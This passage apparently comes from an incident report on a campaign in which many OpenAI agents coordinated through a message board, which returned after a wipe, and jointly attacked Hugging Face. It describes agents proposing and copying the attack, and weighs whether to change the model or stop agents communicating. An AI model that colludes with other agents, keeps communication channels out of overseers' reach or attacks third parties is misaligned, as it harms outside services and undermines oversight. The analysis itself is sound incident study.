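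The boundaries of the group are partly a matter of choice. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, the week OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident, according to beSpacific's repost of their report (2026). But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also covers an earlier stage, in which the message board first appeared and then returned after a wipe. If the agents that used the earlier board belong to the same campaign, the campaign lasted longer and may have involved more than 1,200 agents.

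The group is the better unit for describing the harm, because the agents attacked Hugging Face together. Individual runs are still needed to explain the attack. Their logs can show which agents proposed it, which copied the idea and which refused. OpenAI can then judge whether to concentrate on changing the model or on keeping its agents from communicating.
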